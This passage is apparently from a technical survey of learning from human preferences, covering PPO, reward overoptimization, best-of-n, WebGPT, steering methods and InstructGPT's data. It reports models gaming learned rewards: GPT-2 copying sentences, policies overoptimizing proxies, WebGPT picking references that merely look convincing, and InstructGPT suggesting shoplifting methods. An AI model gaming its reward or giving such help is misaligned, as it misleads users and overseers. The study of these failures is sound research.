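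5. **Clipped update.** The program raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. It maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by the one recorded in step 1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a common choice, a token with a positive advantage and a recorded probability of 0.10 brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.12. A token with a negative advantage brings none once it drops below 0.08. The program also trains the value network to predict the rewards that actually came.

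Clipping is necessary because training uses each batch several times (four in both Ziegler's and Stiennon's work), and the responses become less representative of the policy with every pass. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the batch, whereas the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference model throughout training.

The method uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value network its own parameters because early updates to a shared network could damage the pretrained policy. They initialized it from the reward model. Others who reimplemented this step found that many smaller settings also affect the result.

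### GPT-2 and the copying problem

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Workers supplied by the labeling company Scale AI read a prompt and picked the best of four responses. To train the reward model, the researchers treated each choice as a random draw in which a response with reward $r$ is picked with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, which is the first step of the Plackett-Luce model.

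In two of the four tasks, GPT-2 continued excerpts from novels, and labelers picked the most "positive and happy" or the most "vividly descriptive" continuation. The team trained on 5,000 choices for each task. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to those of the original GPT-2 by 88 to 12 percent for happiness and by 86 to 14 percent for description. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement. Labelers also preferred the happiness model, by 77 to 23 percent, to a version of GPT-2 trained on the output of an automatic classifier for product reviews.

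These tasks depended on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labelers judged only style. When the team trained GPT-2 on the review classifier without the penalty, it produced gibberish. A later programming error showed the separate effects of the reward and the penalty. It reversed the sign of both, so the policy sought the lowest scores while staying close to natural language. While the researchers slept, the model soon came to write only fluent, sexually explicit text, because the instructions told labelers to mark such text down heavily.

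The other two tasks were to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and posts from Reddit, where users often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Each task used 60,000 choices. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones 84 percent of the time for news and 96 percent for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues found these results worrying because in most cases the model was copying whole sentences.

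| Model | Sentences not in the source (news / Reddit) | Accurate summaries out of 30 (news / Reddit) | Labelers preferred the reinforcement learning model over it (news / Reddit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untrained | 92% / 96% | 6 / 6 | 91% / 96% |
| Supervised | 84% / 97% | 19 / 8 | 80% / 97% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3% / 29% | 29 / 26 | |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 70% / 94% | 20 / 11 | 74% / 80% |

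The researchers judged the summaries' accuracy themselves, on 30 articles or posts from each source. A sentence copied whole from an article usually remains true, while the models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged unrelated statements. The model also copied selectively. It began its summary with the first three words of a Reddit post 28 percent of the time, but only 0.2 percent of the time when the post opened with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "so". Even so, labelers liked a program that just returned the first three sentences slightly better than the trained model.

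OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests two causes for the copying in its models' summaries. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, so training reinforced the copying that GPT-2 already did some of the time. Labelers also wanted to work fast, and choosing copied text was a quick way to pick an accurate summary. The researchers disagreed with their labelers about the human-written summaries, which the researchers found accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

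Figures on agreement point the same way. When two people each pick the best of four responses at random, they agree 25 percent of the time. Two of the researchers agreed on 61 percent of Reddit summaries, two labelers on 46 percent, and a researcher and a labeler on 38 percent. For happy continuations the figures were 62, 38 and 44 percent. (The main text of the paper gives the labelers' agreement with each other as their agreement with the researchers; these are the figures in its appendix.)

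The team also compared two ways of collecting labels. In offline collection, people judged only outputs of the original GPT-2. In online collection, they kept judging the current policy's outputs, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times during training. The choice made no difference for style. For summaries, labelers preferred the online model about 65 percent of the time, but these comparisons were noisy. On Reddit, for example, a model trained on 30,000 labels beat the one trained on 60,000. Online labels had to come back within about half an hour, so bad work often went unnoticed until training was over. A fault in any one part also stopped the whole system. Ziegler and colleagues decided that in future they would collect labels in large batches and retrain between batches.

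### Summaries that people preferred

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues, an OpenAI team that overlapped with the earlier one, returned to summarizing Reddit posts. They alternated between collecting large batches of comparisons and retraining on everything collected so far. They used bigger, GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on human-written summaries before starting reinforcement learning. Labelers chose between two summaries instead of four.

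The largest change was in how the team treated labelers. It gave them paid training, a chat room for questions and regular feedback, and dismissed those who performed worst. Before labelers saw a post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post would miss. On a test set of comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Over the whole training set of about 65,000 comparisons, the estimated agreement between labelers and researchers was 73 percent.

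Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit authors' own 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times as large. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still, partly because its summaries were longer. After a correction for length, labelers still preferred its summaries about 65 percent of the time. The models also wrote good summaries of news articles, although the team had trained them only on Reddit posts, more than half of them about relationships.

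The reward model had learned more than word overlap. The larger reward model scored human-written summaries above copies in which the people's roles were swapped 97 percent of the time. But it was biased toward longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the shorter version higher in 63 percent of cases, while people preferred it in 76 percent. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling its size raised it by about 1.8.

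The labels took thousands of hours of work, and reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days. The team could not afford to have the same labelers spend as much time writing demonstrations. Its supervised models learned instead from Reddit users' own summaries, many of which were poor, so the experiment could not show whether collecting comparisons was better than putting the same effort into good demonstrations. Other researchers later reproduced much of the work with open models.

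### Summaries of whole books

A year later, members of the same team ran a version of the missing test while working on a harder problem, summarizing whole novels. Judging such a summary normally means reading the novel, which they estimated would make each label more than 50 times as expensive. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) therefore divided the task. A program cut the book into passages, a model summarized each passage, and the same model then summarized groups of summaries until only one was left. At every level, labelers only had to compare a summary with the short text it was made from.

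The test used passages from the beginnings of books and a model with 6 billion parameters. The same labelers wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and then on 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, the model clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. A comparison also took a third as long as a demonstration, so the advantage per hour of work was larger. A developer with a modest number of demonstrations therefore gains more from adding comparisons than from adding demonstrations, at least on this task.

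The largest model had 175 billion parameters, the same size as GPT-3. The team tested it on the 40 most popular books of 2020, with two labelers reading each book. On a seven-point scale, more than 5 percent of its summaries scored a six and more than 15 percent scored a five, but on average they were far worse than human summaries. They often read like lists of events. Dividing the task also removed context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. Training on the upper levels of the tree was also difficult, and a model trained only on the first group of passages and their joint summary did as well as one trained on every level.

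### When the learned score and human judgment part

A reward model is accurate only on text similar to the responses that people compared. As reinforcement learning raises the score, the policy's output becomes less like those responses, and eventually people like the output less even though the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization. Ibarz and colleagues saw the same failure in Atari games with a frozen reward model.

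Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect of optimizing against a learned reward by training several policies on an earlier version of their reward model with different KL penalties, then asking labelers to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Lower penalties let the policy move much further from its starting point, by 3.8 nats at $\beta = 0.10$, 9.4 at 0.07 and 19 at 0.05. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers' preferences fell further and further below the reward model's predictions, until summaries with higher scores were actually worse. The final models used $\beta = 0.05$ and ended 18 and 14 nats from their starting points.

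Measuring the whole overoptimization curve with human labelers would have taken a huge number of judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model and whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score.

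With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed two simple formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The first formula applies to best-of-n sampling, which needs no training of the policy, and the second to PPO. In both, $a$ gives the initial gain and $b$ the damage from overoptimization, and their values differ between methods and proxies. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and the PPO curve at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the best-of-n curve peaks at 4 nats, and by 16 nats the policy is no better than at the start. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results with 60,000.

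Optimizing against larger proxies did less damage, and $b$ fell smoothly as proxy size increased. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 predicted barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

At any given divergence, runs with the KL penalty had the same gold score as runs without it, which seems to contradict the case for the penalty. The penalty only stopped the policy from drifting further, and ending training earlier would have done the same. This is compatible with the gibberish from GPT-2, which appeared when nothing stopped the drift. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

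They also explain why the gold score falls instead of leveling off. Suppose a proxy's score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting high scores then selects partly for noise, and if the noise varies as much as the reward, only half of the apparent gain is real. But more selection still increases the true reward. For it to fall, the proxy must be systematically wrong outside its training data. For instance, if the longer answer was better in every comparison in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when they are too long.

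Fresh comparisons correct such errors. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model before each, the PPO formula predicts an extra gain of $b\,d \log k$, assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay constant across stages and that the distances add. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, but it is consistent with experience with online labeling in Atari games and GPT-2 summaries.

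The experiment leaves out any difference between what labelers choose and what the developer wants. That difference caused both GPT-2's copying and the simulated robot's false grasp, so more labels of the same kind would not have helped. Stiennon and colleagues addressed the difference by training and supervising the labelers.

Later research extended these measurements. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the PPO formula also fits methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, when GPT-4 judges the responses. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where response quality follows a normal distribution,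 they prove that the largest possible gain from $M$ comparisons and a divergence of $K$ nats grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}.$$

The proof uses two limits on a policy, which can't gain more than its divergence allows and can't do better than picking the best response in the comparisons. A divergence beyond about $\log M$ nats therefore adds no true reward and risks overoptimization. Labeling also has steeply diminishing returns under this rule, because going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 12 percent.

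Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on $M$, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled the comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. When the labels contained no noise, the square root of $\log M$ explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain. The researchers optimized by best-of-n and by reweighting sampled responses, and left tests with human preferences and policy training to future work.

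## Using preferences without reinforcement learning

PPO needs four networks and many settings that affect the result, so researchers also looked for simpler ways to use human judgments. By late 2022, when instruction-tuned models became widespread, they had several methods that used ordinary supervised training or left the language model unchanged.

### Choosing the best of several responses

Best-of-n sampling, also called rejection sampling, needs only a language model and a reward model. The language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

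The model stays the same, but selection changes how often users see each response. To measure the change, give each response a rank $u$, the share of the model's responses that score lower. For a single response, every rank from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The best of $n$ ranks below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence from the reference model is then

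$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

At $n = 16$ this comes to 1.84 nats, and at $n = 64$ to 3.17. The derivation treats ranks as continuous, so the formula is exact only if the model never writes the same response twice and no two responses tie. Several papers, including those by Stiennon and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, treated it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound for real models.

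The bound can be far from the true divergence when responses are short. If a model has only two possible responses, each with probability one half, selection can at most make the better one certain, so the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is. For longer text the bound is usually close, because the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely response. With 16 samples and a $\delta$ of one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats.

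The divergence grows very slowly with $n$. One of Stiennon's PPO models ended 14 nats from its starting point, and best-of-n would need more than three million samples per prompt to reach that divergence. Best-of-n can still overoptimize a flawed reward model, as Gao's curves showed, but it usually stays close to the reference model.

### WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reported the main test of best-of-n before InstructGPT. The OpenAI team gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser that it could use to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages before writing an answer with references. The references let labelers check whether sources supported an answer without doing their own research. People supplied about 6,000 demonstrations of using the browser and about 21,500 comparisons of model answers. Nearly all the questions came from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple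 explanations.

The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations, then optimized its answers against the same reward model, either by sampling n answers and keeping the highest-scoring one (best-of-n) or by training with PPO. With the 175-billion-parameter model, labelers preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation model 68 percent of the time. They preferred the PPO model's answers to the imitation model's only 58 percent of the time. Applying best-of-n to the PPO model brought little further benefit.

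Nakano and colleagues give several possible reasons why best-of-n did better than PPO. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more websites and judge afterward which were useful. PPO also needs careful tuning, and it makes a model's responses less varied, which leaves less to choose from. The comparison may also have favored best-of-n, because the reward model had learned mainly from answers by the imitation model and by best-of-n. The result therefore doesn't show that best-of-n is better than PPO in general. Careful tuning of the imitation model had already closed much of the gap the team first saw between imitation and PPO.

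Beirami and colleagues show that the best of $n$ answers gets a higher reward-model score than a fresh single answer up to $n/(n+1)$ of the time, or 98 percent for 64. Human preference rates, such as the 68 percent, should be lower because the 98 percent counts even the narrowest win as a full win, whereas the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will be almost evenly split on such pairs.

Labelers also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time. A model trained only to imitate the demonstrators would not normally exceed 50 percent, although it might by averaging out their occasional mistakes.

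The method requires 64 attempts at every question, and each attempt can involve up to 100 browsing actions. The team found that some sampling made good use of a fixed computing budget but too much was wasteful. Four samples suited a 760-million-parameter model, and 16 suited one with 13 billion. The method also rewards answers that merely look well supported. WebGPT usually accepted a question's assumptions. When asked whether a wish made in a dream would succeed, it replied that the power of thought can make wishes come true. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure encourages a model to pick references that labelers will find convincing, even if these do not fairly represent the evidence.

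### Training on the selected responses

A developer can do the sampling once, during training, instead of for every question. In filtered fine-tuning, the model writes several responses to each training prompt, a person or a reward model picks the good ones, and supervised fine-tuning raises their probability. The model then gives better answers in a single attempt. OpenAI, for example, trained its FeedME models partly on model responses that labelers had rated highly.

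Repeating the process gives expert iteration, a method that comes from board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) tested it on the game of Hex. A tree search, the "expert", looks several moves ahead and finds better moves than the neural network would choose without searching. The network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate those moves and then guides the next search, making it stronger. AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi, follows the same pattern, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains. For text, writing many responses and scoring them can replace the tree search.

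Repetition is powerful because the gains multiply. If a model learned to imitate the best of 16 responses perfectly, each new response would be as good as the best of 16 old ones, and the best of 16 new responses would match the best of 256 old ones. Two rounds would take only 32 samples per prompt instead of 256, while the divergence would rise from 1.84 to 4.55 nats. Real models imitate imperfectly, and repetition also compounds any mistakes in the reward model. The model also learns nothing from the other responses, because training uses only the best ones.

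### Labels for good and bad text

Developers can use losing responses for training if they label them. Nitish Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce trained CTRL, a 2019 language model, on texts that each began with a control code stating the type of text. A user could then write one of more than 50 codes to get that type of text. The same method works for quality. Raters mark each response as good or bad, ordinary supervised training teaches the model to predict the response given the mark, and users always prompt the model with the "good" mark.

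In the ideal case, the resulting policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x, \text{good}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{good} \mid x)}.$$

This is the same as the exact solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with $\ln P(\text{good} \mid x, y)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1$. Suppose three responses have reference probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and raters would call them good 20, 50 and 90 percent of the time. Conditioning on "good" changes the probabilities to 0.42, 0.30 and 0.27. The worst response is still the most likely, because this produces typical good text rather than the best. Another limitation of CTRL was that its developers had to fix the codes before training. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) also point out in *GeDi* that the codes were less useful for specifying what to avoid.

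Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of bad text directly. At each position the developer names a set $C$ of unwanted tokens and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L_t = -\ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \ln\big(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\big).$$

An unwanted token with probability 0.1 adds 0.11 to the loss if $\alpha$ is 1, and one with probability 0.9 adds 2.30. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to repetition. Ordinary language models of the time tended to repeat themselves, and one continued a sentence about languages in a song by writing "Portuguese" dozens of times. The team counted every earlier word in the passage as unwanted unless it was the actual next word. In a further stage, the model wrote its own continuations, and training penalized the words in repeated phrases.

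In the original model's continuations, 44 percent of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6 percent in human text. Training with both penalties reduced this to 6 percent, and the second stage took only 1,500 updates. Crowdworkers preferred the new model to the old one 82 percent of the time when both used beam search, a method that looks for a highly probable continuation. They preferred it to the old model with nucleus sampling, a common way of adding randomness, only 59 percent of the time, which was not statistically significant. A small group of language researchers preferred the new model in that comparison 83 percent of the time.

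A program chose the unwanted words in these experiments, so people's preferences played no part in the training. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) used datasets in which people had labeled replies as coherent or contradictory. Lowering the probability of the contradictory replies made dialogue models contradict themselves less. However, this method also penalizes the harmless words that make up most of a contradictory reply, and it doesn't ensure that a good reply replaces the bad one.

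### Steering a frozen model

A classifier can also influence each token as a model generates text. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered GPT-2 toward a topic or a mood without changing its parameters. When steered toward a negative mood, GPT-2 continued "The potato" with "is a pretty bad idea". Their method, PPLM, needs either a list of words or a small classifier with about a thousand parameters for each attribute. Before each new token, the program computes how to adjust GPT-2's internal record of the text so far to raise the classifier's estimate for the desired attribute. It makes a small adjustment, usually 3 to 10 times, and then samples the token.

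Like Ziegler and colleagues, Dathathri and colleagues used a KL penalty to keep the text natural, and they also mixed the steered probabilities with GPT-2's original ones. They report that PPLM matched or beat Ziegler's happiness model, which had learned from human choices, on both positivity and fluency. But PPLM is very slow. Krause and colleagues measured it at 3.1 seconds per token with the largest GPT-2, which took 0.06 seconds on its own, so a 256-token passage takes 13 minutes instead of 15 seconds.

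Krause and colleagues proposed GeDi, which uses a small language model trained with two opposite control codes, such as positive and negative. The small model predicts the next token once under each code, and Bayes' rule turns the two predictions into a probability that each token fits the wanted code. If "wonderful" has probability 0.04 under the positive code and 0.01 under the negative one, and the text so far favors neither, it has a 0.8 probability of being positive. A word equally likely under both codes gets 0.5, so a small model trained on film reviews does not push every text toward words like "cinematic". GeDi takes 0.095 seconds per token.

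GeDi multiplies the large model's probability for each token by this estimate raised to a power $\omega$ greater than 1. The power strengthens the effect in the same way that a lower $\beta$ does in reinforcement learning. If the three responses above were single tokens, an $\omega$ of 5 would raise the best one's probability from 0.27 to 0.90. In the experiments, a 345-million-parameter guide made the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2's text significantly less toxic without reducing its linguistic quality. These methods suit style better than instructions because mood and toxicity show in individual words, while a classifier given only the text so far can hardly predict whether an explanation will turn out to be correct.

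### Corrections and written feedback

People show what they think of a chatbot in their replies to it, and those replies can serve as training data. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding" chatbot that estimates from the conversation how satisfied the user is. It saves the user's replies as examples to imitate when the conversation seems to be going well. If the estimate drops, it asks the user what it should have said, and later trains to predict such feedback. This improved its performance on a small-talk dataset, even when it had already trained on all of the dataset's more than 131,000 ordinary examples. If the chatbot overestimates satisfaction, however, it learns to imitate replies from a bad conversation. The method also can't easily teach the chatbot to converse better than its users.

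A written comment contains much more information than a choice between two responses. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, used such comments to improve summaries of Reddit posts:

1. An InstructGPT model summarized 100 posts, and people wrote down what was wrong with each summary.
2. The same model read the post, the summary and the comment and wrote 20 revised versions.
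3. A program converted the comment and the revisions into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and kept the revision closest to the comment.
4. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 chosen revisions.

Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the Reddit users' own 51 percent of the time. The figure was 44 percent for GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries, 35 percent for InstructGPT and 19 percent for plain GPT-3. The revisions included at least one point from the comment 72 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent when the model revised without seeing it.

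With 100 test posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the advantage over fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries is uncertain. The method also relied on much more human feedback than the 100 comments, because the revisions were written by an InstructGPT model, which had already been trained on human feedback. The method needs a very large model. When Scheurer and colleagues asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, those with 175 billion parameters succeeded 36 to 39 percent of the time, and none of the smaller ones exceeded 9 percent.

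### A few carefully written examples

A developer can write a few very good answers instead of collecting many judgments. Solaiman and Dennison, in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), fine-tuned GPT-3 on a small dataset written to reflect chosen values. Their guidelines required concise, factual answers of 100 to 400 words, without personal stories or feelings. The method relies on human judgment to choose the values, write the answers and evaluate the results. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) describes the target as American English and US and international human rights law. It considers the heavy human involvement good progress but costly, and stresses that the result depends on the writers' and evaluators' values.

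Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, started with a prompt instead. Two members of their team at Anthropic wrote 14 conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. A language model that reads these conversations first tends to continue in the same manner, but they take up space and computing time with every request. Context distillation removes that cost. With $C$ for the prompt, $p_0$ for the original model and $X$ for text from a large general collection, it minimizes

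$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

The new model learns to predict text without the prompt the way the original model does with the prompt. This differs from fine-tuning on the prompt. If the prompt were the numbers from 1 to 63, a distilled model would predict 64 next, whereas a fine-tuned one would predict the list again from the beginning.

Both the prompt and its distilled version reduced toxic output, and on toxic prompts they reduced it more in bigger models. The assistant also scored better on tests of harmlessness, although the prompt contained no example of it refusing a harmful request. Contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53 percent of the time, so distillation probably made the responses slightly worse. Askell and colleagues expect both methods to be limited, because a model that imitates an assistant may also imply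 that it can do things it can't, such as book a flight.

### Better judges from public text

Comparisons are expensive, but the web is full of judgments people have already made. In a stage they called preference-model pretraining, Askell and colleagues trained a reward model on millions of these judgments before training it on a small set of comparisons. The judgments came from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that removed vandalism. This stage made learning from the later comparisons much more efficient, even on quite different tasks such as summarization. With 500 comparisons, it helped only models larger than about a billion parameters.

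The method worked better when the team discarded the direct comparison between two answers and trained the model only to rate the label "good" above "bad" for the better answer, and "bad" above "good" for the worse one. With 500 later comparisons, this raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, probably because the model has to unlearn a detailed ranking from Reddit before it can learn a different one.

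The same study found that on tasks with degrees of quality, such as summarization, a model trained on comparisons was much better at picking the better response than a model trained only to imitate good ones. The two did about equally well on tasks where answers are simply right or wrong, such as writing code that passes its tests.

*Cut the CARP* (Matiana, Smith and colleagues, 2021) used written criticism to evaluate stories. The team at EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, collected about 1.3 million reader comments on particular passages of unpublished stories. CARP uses one network to turn a passage into a list of numbers and another to do the same for a comment. Training makes each passage's numbers similar to those of its own comment and different from those of the other comments in a batch of 2,048. The team removed names and direct quotations from the comments because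 these would have revealed which passage each comment was about. To evaluate a new story, a user writes a criticism such as "This kind of drags on" and uses CARP to measure how well it fits the story.

In a test with 200 people, CARP matched the readers' choices among nine possible criticisms more closely than GPT-J, a much larger open language model, did. The test covered only seven short stories, and CARP can't process more than 512 tokens at a time. CARP also doesn't generate text, so, like a pretrained reward model, it has to be combined with best-of-n, filtered fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to improve text.

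### Later use and comparison

Several of these ideas returned in later open models. In 2023, Meta fine-tuned Llama 2, an open-weights model family, on best-of-n responses, as Beirami and colleagues note, and also used context distillation for safety. Other researchers have since trained models to reproduce best-of-n in a single attempt. Also in 2023, Nvidia returned to training on quality labels with SteerLM, and Hugging Face trained StackLLaMA's reward model on Stack Exchange votes. DPO, like unlikelihood training, can lower the probability of rejected text.

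| Method | Data needed | Cost in training | Cost in use | Can it exceed its best examples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Comparisons | Reward model only | $n$ responses per answer | Yes, if the model sometimes writes better ones |
| Filtered fine-tuning, expert iteration | Prompts and a judge | Sampling and supervised training in each round | One response | Yes, over several rounds, while the judge remains reliable |
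| Quality labels | Rated responses | Supervised training | One response | Doubtful, since it aims at typical good text |
| Unlikelihood training | Unwanted words or replies | Supervised training, sometimes with sampling | One response | It removes faults but supplies no better examples |
| PPLM | Word list or small labeled set | Almost none | About 50 times plain generation | In style, perhaps |
| GeDi | Text with opposite labels | Less than a day on one GPU | About 1.6 times plain generation | In style, perhaps |
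| Self-feeding chatbot | Conversations with users | Repeated supervised training | One response | Unlikely to exceed its users |
| Values-targeted data | A small set of careful answers | Short supervised training | One response | Unlikely |
| Context distillation | One prompt and general text | Supervised training | One response, no prompt | Unlikely |
| Preference pretraining, CARP | Public votes, edits or comments | Over a million pairs | Scoring only | Only through a method that uses the scores |
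| Written feedback | 100 comments and a very large model | 20 revisions per comment, then supervised training | One response | Possibly; it about equaled human summaries |

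## The InstructGPT pipeline: what it inherited, added and left unpublished

InstructGPT applied the method that OpenAI had developed on Reddit summaries to a broad range of customer requests. Ouyang and colleagues call this a direct application of RLHF and credit Ziegler's and Stiennon's projects for the three steps. Much of their own work went into finding suitable prompts, preparing labelers for varied tasks and repairing the damage that training did to the model's other abilities.

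### Where the prompts came from

OpenAI wanted to train on real requests, but its customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions, so contractors wrote the first prompts. These were arbitrary tasks, instructions followed by several example questions and answers, or prompts matching uses that people had described when they applied for access to GPT-3. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the contractors' responses and in January 2021 put the resulting model in the Playground, its web page for trying out models. Customers then began to type instructions, and those became the main source of prompts.

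OpenAI notified Playground users that it might train on what they typed. It used no data from customers' finished products. It discarded prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most about 200 per customer, and filtered personal information out of the training prompts. It put each customer's prompts into only one of the training, validation and test sets, so the test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not used in training.

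| Step | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | Total | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Contractors wrote 89 percent of the prompts in the demonstration set, although OpenAI's announcement describes the demonstrations as responses to customers' prompts. The 12,725 examples cover a smaller number of separate tasks, because when a contractor wrote an instruction with several question-and-answer pairs, the team made several training examples from it, each with a different pair as the one to answer. Half of the responses to contractors' prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, and half of those to customers' prompts had 39 or fewer. A group that trains on 13,000 long chat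 answers is therefore using quite different data.

Labelers sorted the reward model's prompts by type. About 46 percent were requests to generate text such as a story or an advertisement, 12 percent were questions without a source text, 11 percent were requests for ideas and 8 percent were chat. Summarization, the subject of most of the earlier work, made up 4 percent. An automatic classifier labeled about 96 percent of the data as English, and the team thought the true share might be 99 percent.

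### The labelers and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. It tested applicants because customers' prompts could touch on sensitive subjects. Researchers checked how often applicants agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and how to rank responses, and graded the responses applicants wrote to delicate prompts. They aimed for 75 percent agreement and an average grade of 6 out of 7. Of the 19 labelers who answered an anonymous survey, about three quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent each, followed by American at 17 percent.

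The labelers agreed with each other on 73 percent of comparisons, the same rate as the researchers in Stiennon's summarization project. To save money, the team usually had only one labeler judge each comparison. The data therefore rarely records where labelers disagreed, and the reward model learned something like an average of their preferences.

The instructions told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues explain that prioritizing harmlessness during training would have required difficult decisions about what a model should refuse, which they left for later. One of their examples shows the effect. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 wrote a list of unrelated questions, while InstructGPT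 suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The team trained its supervised models for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. The loss on unseen demonstrations was rising after one epoch, a sign of overfitting, but labelers' ratings and the reward model's scores kept improving. The loss measures how well a model predicts one person's exact words, and a model can get worse at that while writing better responses. The team therefore used the reward model's score to choose the final supervised models.

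Those models are the "SFT" baselines in the paper's results, but reinforcement learning started from different models, which the team made by training GPT-3 for only two epochs with 10 percent pretraining text mixed in. The latter also served as the reference models for the KL penalty.

### Rankings and the reward model

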